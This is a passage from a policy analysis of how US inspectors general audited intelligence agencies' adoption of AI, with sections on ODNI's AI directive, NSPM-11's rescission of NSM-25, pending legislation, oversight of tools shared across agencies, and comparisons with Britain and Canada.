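- Each inspector general had two years to audit the element's progress and the barriers to it, and to brief the intelligence committees and the defence appropriations subcommittees.
- The DNI had to report every year on progress across the community. The fourth and last of these reports falls due on 23 December 2026, and all four may be classified.

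The inspectors general of the Treasury, Justice and Energy departments published how many of the title's provisions their offices had met in 2024.

| Office | Provisions counted | Left to the office itself | Of those, met | Depended on the DNI or ODNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 23 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| FBI | 15 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| DEA | 15 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Energy | 13 | 2 | 1 | 11 |

These results are not directly comparable, because the auditors selected and grouped the provisions differently. The auditors also seem to have disagreed about at least one provision. The Department of Justice OIG counted a pilot programme for emerging technology projects as complete at both of its agencies, while the Department of Energy OIG found its office still waiting for the DNI's guidelines on such projects. The guidelines had been due in June 2023, and the auditors did not expect them until 2025.

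The last column also combines two different findings. The FBI and the DEA could not complete their ten provisions until ODNI acted, and the Energy Department's auditors reported much the same about the department's 11. Treasury OIG instead asked whether the DNI had consulted the office, as the law required. Staff there said the DNI had done so on 2 of the 16 provisions.

Three of the seven provisions left to the Treasury's office were also stuck, because the DNI had not written the guidelines they depended on. The four offices met 11 of the 16 provisions they could have met on their own. That is a mediocre record, but ODNI's delays held up far more of the law's provisions than the offices' own failings did.

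Four offices missed the deadline for a simpler task, reporting to Congress on a law meant to speed them up. The Treasury's office delivered its report 33 days late. Its acting chief information officer had thought he was drafting only the technical part, and learned on the day of the deadline that he was responsible for all of it. By September 2024, 15 months after the deadline, the FBI and the DEA had not delivered their reports, and the Energy Department's office was still working on its own.

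ODNI had begun work on the missing guidance by the end of 2024. After the auditors finished their fieldwork, an Energy official told them that the DNI had circulated a draft AI policy and asked the elements for information on several of the requirements. The counts therefore describe 2024, and some of the missing guidance has since appeared.

### What the law did not ask the auditors

Congress passed the law on emerging technology about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, when few intelligence offices had much AI to audit, so it made some sense to ask how quickly they were getting it. The 15 provisions on the Justice Department auditors' list cover matters such as budgets, training, purchasing and security clearance for buildings. But an office could meet all of them while using a tool that misses half the relevant reports.

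The law gave auditors one way to examine accuracy, by requiring them to judge whether an element's AI efforts were consistent with the DNI's policies, including any on accurate and reliable use. At the Treasury, auditors had nothing to assess because the DNI had not issued the policies and the office had no AI.

The Justice Department's auditors could assess the FBI against ODNI's July 2020 *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*. The six principles cover matters such as lawfulness, objectivity and human judgement. On accuracy, ODNI promised to "develop and employ best practices for maximizing reliability, security, and accuracy". An auditor can check whether an agency has a council or policy that reflects this promise, but can't use it to fail a tool, because it includes no minimum level of accuracy.

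The audits therefore left out the questions that matter most to someone reading an assessment:

- How often does the tool miss a relevant report or misstate one it finds?
- Has the office tested it on its own material, and which version did it test?
- Do analysts catch the errors before publication?
- Has any published assessment turned out to depend on one?

An auditor could have begun to answer the first of these questions with little work. The DEA's borrowed tool summarized foreign press reports, which are not secret. Comparing 100 summaries with the originals, at ten minutes each, would take about 17 hours. The other questions are harder to answer. No auditor could measure how accurate a tool is on matters such as whether Beijing will attack Taiwan, but an auditor could at least find out whether the office knew that nobody had tested the tool on them.

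### The AI directive and the rescinded memorandum

While the auditors were at work, ODNI was writing its first directive on AI. The Washington Times (2024) reported that summer that John Beieler, the intelligence community's AI chief, wanted it to cover monitoring models after deployment and to hold up regardless of who was in charge. Avril Haines, then the DNI, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up the model registry and required each element to vet the tools it reuses.

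It also contains two rules that affect borrowed tools. If an element expects a change to its AI that could significantly harm another element's work, it must tell the community's chief AI officer at least 30 days ahead. That officer shares the notice "as appropriate" with a council on which every element has a seat. A receiving office may therefore be warned before its provider switches models. But the provider decides whether the change could do significant harm, and it may not know that a model with better average results does worse on sanctions cases.

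The other rule requires that people who receive intelligence data be told, for example through a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced it, unless security or operational reasons prevent this. It is unclear whether "data" includes finished assessments. If it does, part of the disclosure rule that policymakers need already exists, although a watermark would not tell them what the AI had done.

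Much of the directive's risk management is based on the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum President Biden issued that October, which officials call NSM-25. The memorandum's companion framework restricted some uses of AI and set minimum precautions for others. The directive told ODNI to base the intelligence community's own risk rules on those restrictions and precautions.

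President Trump withdrew that foundation on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without listing the guidance. The companion framework is almost certainly included. The directive probably survives, because it cites the National Security Act, the fiscal 2023 law and an older executive order as its authority, not NSM-25. Its registry, notices and labels don't depend on NSM-25, but its minimum precautions are in much more doubt, since ODNI would have to keep them as its own rules or replace them.

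ODNI's web pages do not make clear whether the AI directive and its companion framework still apply. In July 2026 *Intelligence Community Directives*, ODNI's list of current policies, still included the directive, and *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, a page on its public website, still offered the framework. But the list is on an archived site that nobody updates, under a notice that all the policies are under review. An analyst could easily download a framework that no longer applies.

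The new memorandum orders replacements. Officials were to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems by 3 September, and the NSA's director and the DNI were to submit standard methods for testing AI by 3 October. These methods go to two White House officials before any publication, and part of the new policy is in a classified annex, so outsiders may have trouble telling how much of this exists. The memorandum also directs agencies to share the AI they build or adapt with one another where possible, and to start joint exchanges of data and models. If they do, more offices will use tools that someone else tested.

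In March 2026, ODNI was developing a separate framework to "accelerate AI adoption for cybersecurity and other critical technology", as quoted in MeriTalk's *ODNI Claims Progress in Largest-Ever IC Tech Modernization*. That description does not cover the accuracy of analysis.

### Accountability inside the chain of command

NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for the lawful use of AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, broadly welcome this in separate essays in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen points out that under the Biden framework, the newest models went to NIST for voluntary tests, while under NSPM-11, the security agencies build their own means of testing. Horowitz sees more continuity than change, because both Biden and Trump wanted people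 in the chain of command to answer for AI.

An advantage of in-house testing is that the NSA can try a model on secret intercepts, which a civilian laboratory usually can't. But the official who wants the tool may then also oversee the people who judge it, and a responsible commander is not an independent check. Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to stay involved. Nguyen wants it to write the assurance rules into law. Horowitz warns that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that this White House does.

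Critics outside government were harsher. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Washington privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as lip service. Civil liberties are a different matter from accuracy, but a rule on either is weak if it exists only in a presidential memorandum, because the next president can rescind it in a sentence, as Trump did with Biden's.

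### What Congress has done since the audits

Laws are harder to undo, and Congress has begun to ask about more than speed. Section 6602 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, which requires each intelligence element to track its AI's performance, took effect in December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) lists efficacy, safety, fairness, lawfulness and trustworthiness among the things to evaluate. The section also requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to offer elements template contract terms that reduce their dependence on proprietary products.

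This is a clear improvement on 2022, but the section doesn't require inspectors general to check the results or the elements to send them to Congress. An element that evaluates its own tools and reports to nobody has little reason to look hard for faults. Inspectors general can still choose to audit the subject, but they have to weigh it against everything else they might examine.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the committee reported in May, has a whole title on AI. It had not become law when the committee explained it in August, in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Several of its sections would affect analysis:

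- ODNI's chief AI officer would review how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified, and whether they control what AI agents can open.
- The DNI would write policy on the use of agents.
- The DNI would tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before an agency deployed it.
- Directive 203's analytic standards would become law.

Advance notice would help most if "novel" included existing tools put to new uses, such as a press summarizer that the DEA's office starts using on investigative files.

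Putting the analytic standards into law would stop a future DNI from quietly dropping them. It might also make the standards harder to update for machine-written reports, depending on how much detail Congress writes into the statute.

The bill would also remove some oversight. It would end various reports and briefings that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. It would also abolish the statutory post of chief data officer for the intelligence community, whom the AI directive makes responsible for setting standards for documenting training data. Someone else could set those standards, but ODNI would have to assign the job.

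Other sections of the bill deal with AI in lethal targeting, including a review of its risks and a rule on labelling its output. A targeting mistake can kill someone the same day, so it is reasonable for Congress to be stricter about targeting than about strategic papers. The bill would also fund research into how intelligence agencies' use of AI could contribute to unintended escalation. This research is relevant to strategic analysis because a false judgement about a rival's intentions could lead to such escalation.

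### When the tool and the mistake are in different agencies

An inspector general generally has a right to see only their own department's records and has to ask for any held elsewhere. If the Treasury's inspector wanted to know why the CIA's assistant missed the report on the loan talks, the CIA might help, but the inspector couldn't audit the CIA. Recommendations are limited in the same way. The Treasury's auditors addressed theirs to the head of the Treasury's intelligence office, who has no power to fix a CIA search engine.

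The 2024 audits show how a tool shared between agencies can go unexamined. The Justice Department's auditors published nothing about how the provider of the DEA's tool had vetted it, and the Energy Department's auditors left out the laboratories' work for other agencies. The inspectors of the agencies that pay for that work may examine it, but the law did not require them to. It required each audit to include the intelligence element's own purchasing, personnel, budget and operations staff, but did not mention any agency that lent the element a tool.

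The inspector general of the intelligence community is in a better position, because this official's remit covers programmes under the DNI's authority, which should include the model registry, the waivers and the 30-day notices. Section 6721 also required this official to assess one matter that crossed agency lines, namely how well the DNI coordinated best practice, shared contracts and the exchange of information on AI. That is the closest the law came to covering shared tools, and most of the resulting detail is in a classified annex.

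The inspectors could also audit one tool together, since they already coordinated their methods in 2024. Suppose the Treasury's inspector checks 40 papers that relied on the assistant and finds that the search missed an important report in six. The CIA's inspector finds that the same search missed a report in one of 40 CIA papers. Either result alone might look like bad luck or an ordinary error rate, but together they suggest that the tool works much worse on the Treasury's subjects. The two inspectors could then address recommendations to both agencies. The community's inspector general would be the obvious person to organize a joint audit.

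Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from these reviews. The audit of the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research and the evaluation of the NSA are both classified. The detailed public audits therefore cover two offices that borrow AI, one that had none, and the FBI, but not the NSA, which is much more likely to lend tools than to borrow them. An inspector could publish some findings without helping an adversary, such as whether the agency tests a tool before lending it and whether borrowers receive the results.

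### Britain and Canada

The London campaign group Privacy International examined British practice in November 2026 and concluded in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that the government keeps exempting the intelligence services from rules on AI, so that they use it "with few guardrails or consequences". The group had argued in its *Response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025) that British governments had for nearly a decade missed chances to give AI tools a proper legal basis.

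The group had to work from leaks, procurement notices and officials' public remarks, and it hedges its findings about what the agencies do with words like "appear" and "likely". Those findings mostly concern surveillance, such as tracking movements and mapping relationships, rather than the quality of assessments. The finding about exemptions is firmer, because anyone can read the law. No official reply to the November report appears to be public.

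In an earlier dispute, the agencies lobbied for lighter rules on the large sets of personal data that they search and could use to train AI, according to a Guardian report cited by Verdict. The independent reviewer David Anderson proposed loosening the safeguards on some of that data.

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects how MI5, MI6 and GCHQ use their surveillance powers. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees all three agencies and the body that writes assessments for ministers. Both overseers were set up mainly to check whether agencies act lawfully and spend sensibly, and neither routinely measures how often an analytic tool is wrong. But because each covers several agencies, a tool that GCHQ lends to MI5 stays within the remit of both.

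Until 2019, Canada had one review body for its security service and another for its signals intelligence agency, and neither could follow a case into the agency the other reviewed. It then created a single agency that can review national security work in any federal department. The United States has far more offices and people to cover, so a single inspectorate might be unwieldy. But the country could get much of the benefit by giving one inspector general the right to review a shared tool both at the agency that lends it and in the offices that use it.

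### Whether oversight costs too much time

The White House argues in NSPM-11 that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy" while rivals pressed ahead with little regard for human oversight. Delay may cause America to miss a warning if China's analysts have a tool that reads everything while America's are still waiting for a committee to approve one.

The audits only partly support this. The Treasury's office was waiting for rules that the DNI had not written, and the FBI's ethics council had paused most of its reviews because the rules were changing. Both offices would probably have moved faster under stable rules, even fairly strict ones. They were also held back by a lack of money, which looser rules would not have fixed.

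A delay can do less harm than a fault. Suppose an accuracy review takes 40 days, as the FBI council's approvals did on average, and the tool would have saved 60 analysts half an hour each per working day. Over about 28 working days, the delay loses them 840 hours. If an undetected fault would later force the office to redo 50 papers at 80 hours each, it would take up 4,000 hours, so the review should save time overall if its chance of catching such a fault is above 21 percent. This calculation leaves out the harm done if a policymaker acts on one of the faulty papers, which could far outweigh the wasted hours. It also leaves out any warning that the tool might have found during those 40 days.

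While a new tool is under review, an agency can reduce the delay by letting analysts use it to sort press reports but not to make key judgements. Waivers are faster, but they can weaken oversight. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* describes a 2026 directive that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that these waivers require no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date. Intelligence elements must at least report their waivers to ODNI, if that part of the AI directive still applies.

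The argument about speed is mostly about approvals, which come before a tool goes into use, whereas inspectors general usually audit it afterwards. An audit takes staff time and may cause embarrassment, but analysts can keep using the tool while auditors compare its summaries with the originals. Congress could add accuracy checks to the next round of audits without delaying deployment.
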